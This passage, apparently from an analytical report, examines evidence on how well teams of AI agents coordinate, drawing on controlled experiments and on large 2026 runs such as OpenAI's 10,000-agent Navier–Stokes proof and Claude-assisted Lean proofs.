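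Using different models helps more, but not enough to make agents independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges that combines several models with several prompts. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, the lower correlation raises the upper limit on the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 2.9. In Tang and Yang's data, proposals from different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap with human papers.

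Lower correlation doesn't always prevent shared mistakes, because two models that are often wrong will sometimes be wrong together by chance. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used models' internal states to predict whether they accepted various claims. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal states, that share rose slightly.

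Choosing models by how differently they fail seems to work better than choosing the most accurate ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members of each. This raised one measure of effective panel size by 25–56% and panel accuracy by 0.1–1.1 points, even though the new members were less accurate individually.

Developers can also assign different approaches to different groups of agents, as OpenAI has done, instead of relying on the agents to think of them. Fine-tuning agents on different material might change their thinking more deeply, but there is little direct evidence on how much it would reduce shared errors. It would also lose some of the advantages of identical copies, since separately trained specialists are harder to merge and may not be able to exchange internal states. A laboratory might therefore use a few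 differently trained models to choose its experiments, where variety matters most, and identical copies to run them.

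## Controlled tests of agent teams and of ways to organise them

A laboratory that runs thousands of agents has to decide which agents communicate with each other. Engineers call this pattern the team's topology. In an open forum, every agent can read every other agent's posts. By Brooks's formula, a forum of 10,000 agents has about 50 million pairs. If each agent posted one 500-token report, an agent would have to read about 5 million tokens to stay current, five times what fits in a million-token context.

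In a tree, such as a chain of command, 10,000 agents need only 9,999 links. If every manager has ten subordinates, it has just 5,000 tokens of reports to read. But most agents are then four levels below the top, and every report leaves something out. If each report keeps 90% of what matters, about 66% reaches the top, and if each keeps 80%, only 41% does. With a hundred subordinates per manager, the tree has only two levels below the top. That would let 81% through at the higher rate, but each manager would have to read ten times as much. (The percentages are illustrative.)

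The fourth premise of the argument for easy coordination, that losses grow slowly as agents are added, therefore depends on how much agents need to know about each other's work. Both topologies work if agents need to know almost nothing, but fail if they need to know nearly everything. Several research groups have measured teams' losses by varying team size or topology while keeping other conditions as similar as they could.

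### Teams and single agents with the same budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same prompts, tools and computing budget, and changed only how the agents were organised. They compared one agent working alone, the single-agent baseline, with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work alone and software joins their outputs without comparing them.
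- In a centralised team, a managing agent called an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other agent in rounds of debate.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also send each other some messages.

The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, topology and benchmark, up from 180 in the first versions. The main experiments used teams of up to four agents. The table shows how the average score changed under two of the topologies, compared with a single agent.

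| Task | One agent's score | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

Decentralised teams did best on web tasks (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Across all tasks and team structures, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average.

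The big differences in results come from how well each task can be divided among agents. To analyse a company, one agent can read its regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do these one after another and runs out of budget before it has looked at everything. In the Minecraft task, a single agent makes an item, such as a wall, by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any agent could see both immediately, and only the third agent's work was necessary. The two tasks scored almost the same on a measure of complexity (0.41 and 0.42), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the results.

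Teams also spent much of their budget on talking. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

where n is the number of agents. It predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. They concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too little of the budget left to reason well. But a laboratory that adds agents will normally add computing power too, and in that case each agent's share doesn't have to shrink. In a smaller test with one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

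The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread because they estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of token use. By the simpler measure of tasks failed, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent.

Comparing agent teams with single agents on the same budget is like comparing four people working for one month with one person working for four months. Brooks's argument implies that human teams would usually do worse in that comparison too, but people work in teams anyway because one person would take too long. Kim and colleagues compared scores, so a team that scored slightly lower than a single agent but finished in a third of the time would count as a failure. Their results are good evidence about whether teams use computation efficiently,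 but weak evidence about whether teams would speed up research.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. The number comes from a statistical model that predicts scores from the properties of the model, task and team. The part that produces the threshold is

(0.040 − 0.236 × P) × log(1 + n),

where P is the single agent's score, and both P and the logarithm are measured in standard deviations from their averages. The bracket is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that, adding agents lowers the predicted score.

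On the two benchmarks that Kim and colleagues added later, bug fixing and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, each score came from only 20 tasks and had a typical margin of error of about 20 points either way.

The exact threshold of 45% is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data are compatible with thresholds well above or below 45%. The study also used only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark aren't independent. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the second coefficient was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's score remained significant, which they take as strong support for the threshold. But its coefficient is positive, so it mainly shows that teams do better on tasks where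 single agents also do better.

The averages in the table don't follow the rule very closely either. Single agents scored 62.9% on office tasks, yet decentralised teams did better. On command-line tasks, single agents scored only 34.4%, yet centralised teams did much worse. In the version published in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing between one agent and a team, not a universal principle.

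*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, November 2026) objects even to treating it as a general threshold. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the possible gain shrinks as the baseline rises. Nobody assigned baseline scores at random, so tasks with high baselines may also differ from the others in ways that matter more than the baseline itself. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for a sudden change in the results of several studies and found none. In one of these studies, which gave teams and single agents equal budgets of thinking tokens, single agents did better on average at all but the smallest budget, whatever their baseline score.

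He also shows how a threshold could arise without being the same everywhere. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with the wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents start out right, discussion lowers accuracy whenever

p > a / (a + b).

With a = 18% and b = 22%, the threshold is 45%. If a checker blocked three-quarters of the harmful switches, b would fall to 5.5% and the threshold would rise to about 77%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi presents this as an illustration, because nobody has measured these probabilities for the teams that Kim and colleagues tested. If it is roughly right, the threshold depends on how easily agents can check answers, which varies enormously between research fields.

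Even if the 45% threshold is real, it would matter less for research than for routine work. As models improve, single agents pass a 45% success rate on more existing tasks, and teams become less useful for those tasks. But researchers mostly work on unsolved problems, where a single agent's success rate is usually low.

### How much of a team's gain is just extra computation

Experimenters often compare a team of five agents with one agent that answers once. The team has then used at least five times as much computation, and a single agent with the same budget could have answered five times and taken a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi separates the two effects:

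team − one answer = (team − vote) + (vote − one answer).

The last term is what extra computation adds without any communication, and the term before it is what the team adds beyond that. He reanalysed experiments by Choi and colleagues in which a model scored 67.0% on average when it answered once. Five agents that debated their answers scored 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points, but a vote on the five answers they gave before debating scored 74.7%. Extra computation therefore added about 7.6 points, and the debate lowered the score by 3.1.

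He applied the same reasoning to 516 team configurations from nine studies. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than voting or a single agent on a similar budget, and they did better in only 26% of cases. Of 123 teams that had beaten a single answer, 53 lost their advantage when compared with several answers.

These averages may understate what teams can do, because six of the nine studies started from a sceptical view of teams, and many of the tests were exam-style questions that don't need dividing up. Teams did better in a few special cases. When each side had only 100 tokens to think with, teams were 7.7 points ahead, but from 500 tokens upward they were slightly behind. On one benchmark, a team with tools that people had built for the task scored 96.5%, while voting agents without those tools scored 57.0%.

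Debate also gets expensive quickly. If K agents debate for T rounds and read each other's latest answers before each new round, they use as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

independent answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. With r = 0.2, three rounds among five agents cost as much as 23 independent answers, and three rounds among 100 agents cost as much as 4,260. The cost per agent rises from 4.6 answers to 42.6. This is the same growth in pairs that makes an open forum impractical for 10,000 agents.

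In his own experiment, five copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 exam questions for three rounds. They got 56.7% right, while a vote on 16 independent answers got about 58.1% right with fewer tokens, a difference well within the margin of error. All five debaters agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that answered separately. This fits the earlier evidence that agents conform to a majority.

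Debate adds so little here because agents that have read the same question and know the same things can't give each other new evidence. Talking may help them think, but so would thinking for longer alone. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which communication could do more: the agents hold different information, something outside the team can check their answers, or the agents make different errors. Research often meets the first two. An agent that has just run an experiment knows something the others don't, and the others can repeat the experiment to check the result.

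He tested the first condition too, and the same small model failed badly. Five agents had to choose one of four candidates. The facts they shared favoured a wrong candidate, and the facts that pointed to the right one were divided among them. One agent with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The debating team chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and this rose to 24.8% when the software replaced the team's messages with messages about other problems. Having useful information to exchange was not enough, because the agents rarely exchanged all of it. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases.

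### Teams in which nobody has all the data

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this condition on a larger scale in *SILO-BENCH*. They divided the data for each of 30 computing tasks equally among the agents in teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and no agent could complete the task without the others. The agents communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, and decided for themselves what to send. The researchers ran 1,620 experiments in total, using three open models.

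The tasks had three levels of difficulty. In first-level tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent could collect a partial result from each of the others. In second-level tasks, such as computing running totals, agents mostly needed information from their neighbours. In third-level tasks, such as sorting a list, any agent might need data from any other. Liu and colleagues also gave all the data to a single agent, to see how much of the difficulty came from the task itself. The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

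| Level | One agent, data for 2 | Team of 2 | Loss | One agent, data for 50 | Team of 50 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting results | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% | 33.3% | 18.0% | 46% |
| Exchanging with neighbours | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31% | 30.0% | 6.0% | 80% |
| Exchanging with everyone | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 100% |

Pairs thus did 15% to 49% worse than a single agent, and teams of 50 did 80% to 100% worse on the two harder levels. But the total amount of data grew with the team, which made the task harder for the single agent too. On the second level, the team's success rate fell from 62% for pairs to 6% for teams of 50, while the single agent's fell from 90% to 30%. Much of the teams' decline therefore came from the larger amount of data and not from coordination. The gap also didn't always grow with team size. On the second level, teams of 100 did 62% worse than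 a single agent, a smaller gap than for teams of 50.

The scoring was also strict, because the success rate is the share of agents that gave the correct final answer. In a laboratory, one agent with the answer would usually be enough, as long as the others knew whom to ask. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, had a success rate of 40.6% on the easiest level even with 100 agents, but zero on the hardest level with 50 or more agents.

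The problem in larger teams was that each agent heard from a smaller share of the team, not that agents were overwhelmed with messages. Judging from the figures for DeepSeek-V3.1, each agent sent about 3 messages in a team of two and about 14 in teams of 20 and 100. Between 20 and 100 agents, the total therefore grew roughly in line with team size, much more slowly than the number of pairs. In one run, an agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. Such premature answers were the most common failure and occurred in 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed.

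In other runs, agents had the information but disagreed about the result or calculated it wrongly. One team of 100 gave 12 different answers to the same problem, although 86 agents agreed on one of them. Teams often found a sensible way to route messages without being told to. When they had to find the largest number, for example, agents sent nearly all their messages to one agent. But on the hardest level, teams with such a leader did worse because it received more data than it could handle.

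A fixed procedure could prevent some of these failures. For example, an agent could check a list of its colleagues before submitting, or a team could appoint one agent to announce the answer. A conventional program would do all 30 tasks easily, so agents that can write programs might do better to write one than to pass numbers around. The experiment tests whether agents can invent a procedure and follow it reliably, and these three models were much better at inventing procedures than at following them reliably.

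### How many agents a programming project can use

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for Brooks's law in teams of 1 to 32 agents that built small web applications, such as an online shop or a library catalogue. They varied only the number of agents and kept the instructions and the model, a version of Kimi K2, the same. As teams grew, the tokens used per agent first fell and then rose. They were lowest at about eight agents for seven of the eight applications, and at six for the other. Total token use kept rising.

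Wu and colleagues call the region around eight agents efficient, but tokens per agent is a poor measure of efficiency. An agent with nothing to do uses very few tokens, so a team could lower its average by adding idle members. Brooks's law is about delay, but this part of the study measured neither how long the teams took nor how well their applications worked. It shows that tokens per agent eventually rise as teams grow, which makes the law plausible for agents but doesn't really test it.

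Wu and colleagues did measure quality and time in a second experiment, based on Brooks's suggestion of organising programmers like a surgical team, with a few specialists around one lead. In their agent version, specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator, so the number of links grows in proportion to the number of agents. On five small applications, it completed 84% of the required features on average, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system that also gives agents specialised roles. But it used four times as many tokens (7,637 against 1,896) and took 136 seconds instead of 24, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation rather than the better organisation.

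The comparison with Claude Code, the single-agent baseline, is more useful because it used about as many tokens as the surgical team. The team completed 85.7% of the features and Claude Code 82.0%, a small difference for five applications. The team took 214.5 seconds on average and Claude Code 159.7, although most of that gap came from one application. For projects this small, a good topology seems to let a team roughly match one agent, but it doesn't make the work faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that pairs of models did worse together than one model did alone.

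### Teams that reorganise as results come in

These experiments all used tasks with known answers. In research, though, the best way to divide the work may change with every result. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built a team for this kind of work, with no central planner. Its agents read a shared record of experiments, form groups around hypotheses that look promising, and criticise each other's proposals before using computing power on them. They also record failures so that other agents don't repeat them.

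Gao and colleagues compared this team with earlier AI agents that had the same budget for experiments:

- On 24 machine-learning tasks in biomedicine, it reached the 74th percentile of the leaderboards on average, 8.33% better than the strongest earlier agent.
- When the task was to improve the training of a small language model, it reached a target accuracy 1.9 times as fast as Autoresearch, a single-agent system.
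- Starting from a version of that training method which was already highly optimised, it found seven further improvements, and the single agent found none.
- It discovered a method for predicting how well variants of a protein work. Across 217 data sets, the method's predictions were 6.5% better than the previous best, as measured by how well they ranked the variants.

These are the most encouraging results for the fourth premise, because the work resembles real research and the team beat a single agent. The seven improvements suggest that the team could keep making progress where one agent had run out of ideas. But the compared systems differ in many ways besides their topology, so shared records or better criticism might help a single agent just as much.

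Agents with equal budgets for experiments can also use different numbers of tokens. Agents that discuss every proposal probably use more tokens per experiment than an agent that simply tries things. That is worthwhile in a laboratory where experiments are expensive and tokens are cheap. Kim and colleagues held tokens fixed, so discussion left a team in their study with fewer tokens for reasoning. This may explain part of the difference between the two results.

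### Training agents to work in teams

The main reply to the negative results is that developers had trained most of these models mainly to do tasks alone or to help one user, and never to work in teams. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) points out that few benchmarks test long collaborations in which each agent sees only part of the situation, which leaves it unclear whether current training produces agents that can collaborate. Developers are also unlikely to improve teamwork much if they don't measure it.

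Many of the models are also old. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' main experiments, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, and Llama 3.1 8B is older and far smaller. Newer models may have already overcome some of these failures. In Anthropic's test of groups whose members each held different facts, Claude Mythos 5 did far better than the other models. Yadav and colleagues found that simple instructions on how to cooperate can also help, and training could presumably teach the same habits.

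In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would start training agents to work together. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did so for its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026. It used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach an orchestrator when to create subagents and what to ask of them. The orchestrator could run up to 100 subagents at once, in a mode that Moonshot calls an agent swarm.

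Orchestrators tend to do everything themselves at first, so Moonshot initially rewarded the model for running subagents in parallel and later phased this reward out. Moonshot measured speed by the longest chain of steps, counting only the slowest subagent at each stage, so creating subagents helped only if it shortened that chain.

Moonshot reported that the swarm finished some tasks up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for one agent. But a single agent scored 74.9% when it cleared old material from its context as the context filled up. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from keeping contexts short, which a single agent can also do. The gain in speed is harder to get without a swarm, and it matters more for the pace of research.

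The swarm shows that training can make agents better at delegating, which is only part of teamwork. Moonshot kept the subagents' weights fixed during this training, so the subagents didn't learn to question their instructions or warn each other about mistakes. Web search is also unusually easy to divide among agents. Kimi K2.6, released later in 2026, raised the limit to 300 subagents, but this doesn't show how much the last hundred contribute.

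Better training won't necessarily make teams a better choice than single agents, because single agents are improving too. A fair test of the reply would compare a trained team with an equally new model working alone, with the same budget and its context prepared just as carefully.

### What a fair comparison with human teams would need

The argument for easier coordination among agents is that they lose less than people do when they work together. An experiment in which a team of agents does worse than one agent can't settle this, because a team of people might lose even more. Four people who had to split the work of building one Minecraft wall would also get in each other's way. One agent is also an unusually strong baseline. It can read hundreds of pages in a few minutes and keep them all in its context, so it often has less to gain from colleagues than a person would.

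A fair test would measure each kind of team against its own members. If n workers together produce some amount of useful output in a week, their efficiency is

efficiency = team's output / (n × one worker's output).

Suppose eight people produce four times as much as one person, and eight agents produce six times as much as one agent. The people's efficiency is then 50% and the agents' is 75%, so the agents coordinate better, even if each person is far better at the job than each agent. The fourth premise depends most on how fast efficiency falls as teams grow, so the experimenters would have to test several team sizes.

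The tests would also need projects too big for one worker to finish in the time available, since a team has little advantage on anything smaller. The projects should be new to everyone, and both kinds of team should have the same tools and be free to organise themselves. Experts who don't know which team did the work should judge the results, because counting finished tasks or lines of code would reward duplicated effort.

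None of the experiments described above included human teams, and there doesn't seem to be a published test that meets these conditions. One likely reason is the cost, since testing one person alone and teams of 2, 4, 8 and 16 takes 31 people, and ten week-long runs at each size would take 310 person-weeks of skilled work. The study of immigration and social policy by Alizadeh and colleagues did compare AI agents with human teams. But each agent worked alone, and nobody varied the size of the human teams, so the study doesn't show whether agents or people lose more by working together.

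## What runs with hundreds or thousands of agents have shown

In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and they found a proof in less than four days. The group was a hundred times larger than the largest in SILO-BENCH. A project like this has no control group, so it can't be used to measure coordination overhead. But OpenAI published enough figures to estimate how much the agents communicated, and laboratory experiments can't provide that estimate for a population this large.

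### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to speed up without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. A singularity seemed unlikely because viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth motion out. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

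OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, and its centre shrinks and speeds up while its energy stays finite. The work went as follows:

1. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It started agents on all the open ones and a few other problems, using an unreleased model that was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
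2. OpenAI divided the agents into groups of various sizes, and agents could message others in their own group. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
3. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They proved that a singularity can form there even when no outside force acts on the fluid.
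4. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It also switched them to a further trained version of the model when one became available.
5. The groups tried different approaches for a while. OpenAI then used Codex to combine the most useful insights from each group, and gave the groups new prompts based on them.
6. One of the groups guided in this way, with about 10,000 agents running at once, reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

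### How rarely the agents communicated

OpenAI reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. It doesn't break these totals down, but across 10,000 agents they average about 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, or about three messages an hour over 88 hours. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens per message sent. If a typical message was 500 tokens long, messages made up about 1% of the agents' output.

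The hourly rate is rough, because OpenAI moved many of the agents in partway through. If the Euler group started at the same time as the first agents, only about 38 hours were left after it finished, and an agent that sent 270 messages in that time would have averaged about seven an hour. The ratio of tokens to messages is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on how many agents there were or how long each one worked. By either measure, the agents mostly worked alone.

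The agents can't all have read every message, either. If the messages averaged 500 tokens, all 2.7 million would total 1.35 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what fits in a million-token context. If each message went to a single recipient, the agents used at most about 5% of the 50 million channels between them. OpenAI hasn't said who wrote to whom, so the agents might have formed small clusters, reported to a few leaders or organized themselves in some other way.

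On all the other problems combined, including Euler, the agents sent 2.2 million messages and produced about 170 billion tokens, or one message per 77,000 tokens. The Navier–Stokes agents therefore sent somewhat more messages per token, perhaps because they had more progress to report.

These figures support the fourth premise, that losses grow slowly as agents are added, since a very large group solved a very hard problem without anything close to the growth in communication channels that Brooks described. But a group can send few messages and still coordinate badly. Agents in SILO-BENCH's larger teams also contacted only a small fraction of their teammates, and often failed for that reason. Some of OpenAI's 10,000 agents may have spent days on ideas that others had already ruled out.

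### What people contributed

People did much of the coordinating. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, wrote the versions of each one and decided which groups would work on them. After seeing the Euler result, they decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem and moved agents to it. A research director makes similar decisions about budgets and staff, but thousands of agents are much easier to move to a new problem in one afternoon than thousands of mathematicians.

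OpenAI, not the agents, also came up with the idea of using Codex to combine the groups' insights. This was a sensible way to organise the work, because groups that can't see each other's answers are less likely to conform to a mistaken majority, and they can still learn from each other later. OpenAI doesn't say how much combining the insights helped or how many useful ideas the summaries left out.

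The agents also built on years of human mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They constructed an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution to the equations, and combined them into a new solution with a singularity. By 2023, they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so the remaining step was to keep it smooth, as the Millennium problem required.

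That step was difficult but much better defined than the original problem. Once mathematicians have found a promising strategy, thousands of agents can try variations of it at once. The run is weaker evidence that a large population could have come up with the strategy.

Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were using AI to work on closely related problems. By August 22 they had a computer-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, after what Buckmaster described as slow progress for most of a year. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from their work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release, though it can't rule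 out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. According to Scientific American, OpenAI said its Euler proof used a totally different method from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which a singularity forms without any outside force (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Their written proof was still incomplete at the time. Two mathematicians with AI tools seem to have gone further than OpenAI's 10,000 agents, but they took longer and could learn from OpenAI's proof.

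### Whether the run needed 10,000 agents

The Euler result took about 100 agents 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes result took at most 880,000 agent-hours, 176 times as many. If the group only reached full size in the last 38 hours, the total would be closer to 380,000. We can't tell from these figures what the extra agents added, because the two groups worked on different problems and the Navier–Stokes agents started with the Euler result.

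OpenAI didn't report trying the same problem with fewer agents, so we don't know whether a hundred agents would have found the proof in the same 88 hours, taken two weeks, or never found it. To measure the benefit of a larger population, OpenAI would have to give groups of different sizes the same problem, model and starting information, and repeat this for enough problems to average out luck. To measure the benefit of communication, it would also have to include groups whose members couldn't exchange messages.

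Without that second comparison, nobody can tell whether the agents worked as a team. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent had an independent 1 in 3,000 chance of finding the proof alone. A hundred agents would then succeed about 3% of the time, and 10,000 would succeed about 96% of the time, without sending any messages. Alternatively, the proof might have needed hundreds of intermediate results from different agents. OpenAI's account fits either possibility, or a mixture of the two.

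Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the computing for the run cost several million dollars. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that finding the proof cost $2.7 million, or about $270 per agent. The software developer Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, of which the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

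Most of the mathematical problems that AI has solved seem to have needed far less computation than the Navier–Stokes run. Binder found enough data to estimate the cost of solving nine others, and the average was $110, less than half the cost of one agent in the Navier–Stokes run. Even the most expensive of the nine used about one eight-thousandth as much computation as Navier–Stokes. The estimates leave out failed attempts, and they are very uncertain because AI companies release little data. Still, Binder counts 32 of the 100 most-studied open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to December 2026, and it seems unlikely that many of those solutions needed thousands of agents. Better models probably explain more of this progress than better coordination does.

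### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It is the claim that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, from which mathematicians can learn a lot about how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge announced on November 20, 2026 that he had proved it with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, certified the proof the next day.

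A single mathematician guided the AI in this project, at least according to Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right version of the full problem. Claude then contributed dozens of steps that amazed him. In the one he describes, the argument builds a long chain by repeating a construction from number theory, and Claude suggested that the chain have √X links for a sum of length X.

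The letter's timeline covers about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16, and starts with a related OpenAI result. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

There seems to be no public count of the agents that worked on the Riemann proof, or any account of which stages they worked on in parallel, so we can't conclude from it that one expert with one AI system can do as much as 10,000 agents. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge works for a company with enormous computing resources and hasn't said how much he used. The proof does show that an expert's judgement about where to look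 was still valuable in November 2026, even on a problem where the AI did most of the work near the end.

Anthropic has said more about an earlier attempt in August, which didn't prove the hypothesis. Axios reported in *AI is changing math* (2026) that employees asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and encouraged it to continue after a first run failed. One main session coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. They tested 650 ideas that didn't work, according to TechSpot, but raised the share of zeros proven to be on the line, previously 41.6%. Some subagents acted as "referees," according to Anthropic's record of the run, and two of the company's mathematicians also examined the result.

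| Project | Agents | Time | Agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the Riemann function (August) | About 60 | A day and a half | Up to about 2,200 |
| Euler equations | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | About 5,000 |
| Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 | 88 hours | Up to 880,000 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Not public | About six weeks | Not public |

The August run used 31 million output tokens, about as many as two or three average agents used in the Navier–Stokes run. It had a simple hierarchy and produced a new mathematical result, though one far less important than either of the later proofs.

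### Millions of lines of code

Agent teams have also written some very large programs. In August 2026, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a computer can check a proof only if someone writes every step in code. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents finished in 11 days, writing more than a million lines a day. They turned a 129-page proof into 13 million lines of code (Udinmwen, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, 2026).

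The agents divided the work by writing statements of intermediate theorems, checking each other's statements and then proving them. Lean makes this unusually easy because, once a team has agreed on a theorem's statement, one agent can use it in a larger proof while another is still proving it, and neither needs to know how the other's part works. Human programmers get the same advantage from components with an agreed format. Lean also checks each finished proof automatically, so the agents don't need to trust each other's reports or follow Brooks's recommendation to spend half the schedule on testing.

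But Lean can't check whether an intermediate statement is the one the project needs. If an agent states a theorem wrongly, others may waste days trying to prove something false, or prove something true that nobody can use. So it made sense for the agents to check each other's statements before proving them.

The unplayable fantasy games that Anthropic's agents built were much harder to check than the work on Fermat's Last Theorem. A program can test whether a game's code runs, but it can't easily test whether the controls make sense or the parts fit together into a good game. Most commercial software is harder to check than the Fermat work but easier than the games. The success with Fermat's Last Theorem is therefore good evidence about large agent teams whose work a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about other software.

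Even in mathematics, automatic checking doesn't guarantee that people can use the result. The Riemann proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Alpöge released no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Agents that can absorb long texts quickly may be able to use a proof of that length, but human mathematicians will need a much shorter one to learn from.

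Agents can also produce two versions of a proof that don't match. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written proof. The Lean version still proves the theorem, but that doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Large organisations have a similar problem, as their documentation often differs slightly from what the engineers built.

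Checking also costs money. Binder estimates that writing an AI-generated proof in Lean cost an average of $940 across 49 problems. That is more than eight times the average cost of solving a problem, based on the nine problems with data on solving costs. The two groups of problems are different, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that verification can take up most of the computing budget, even when a computer does all the checking.

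### When interaction helps

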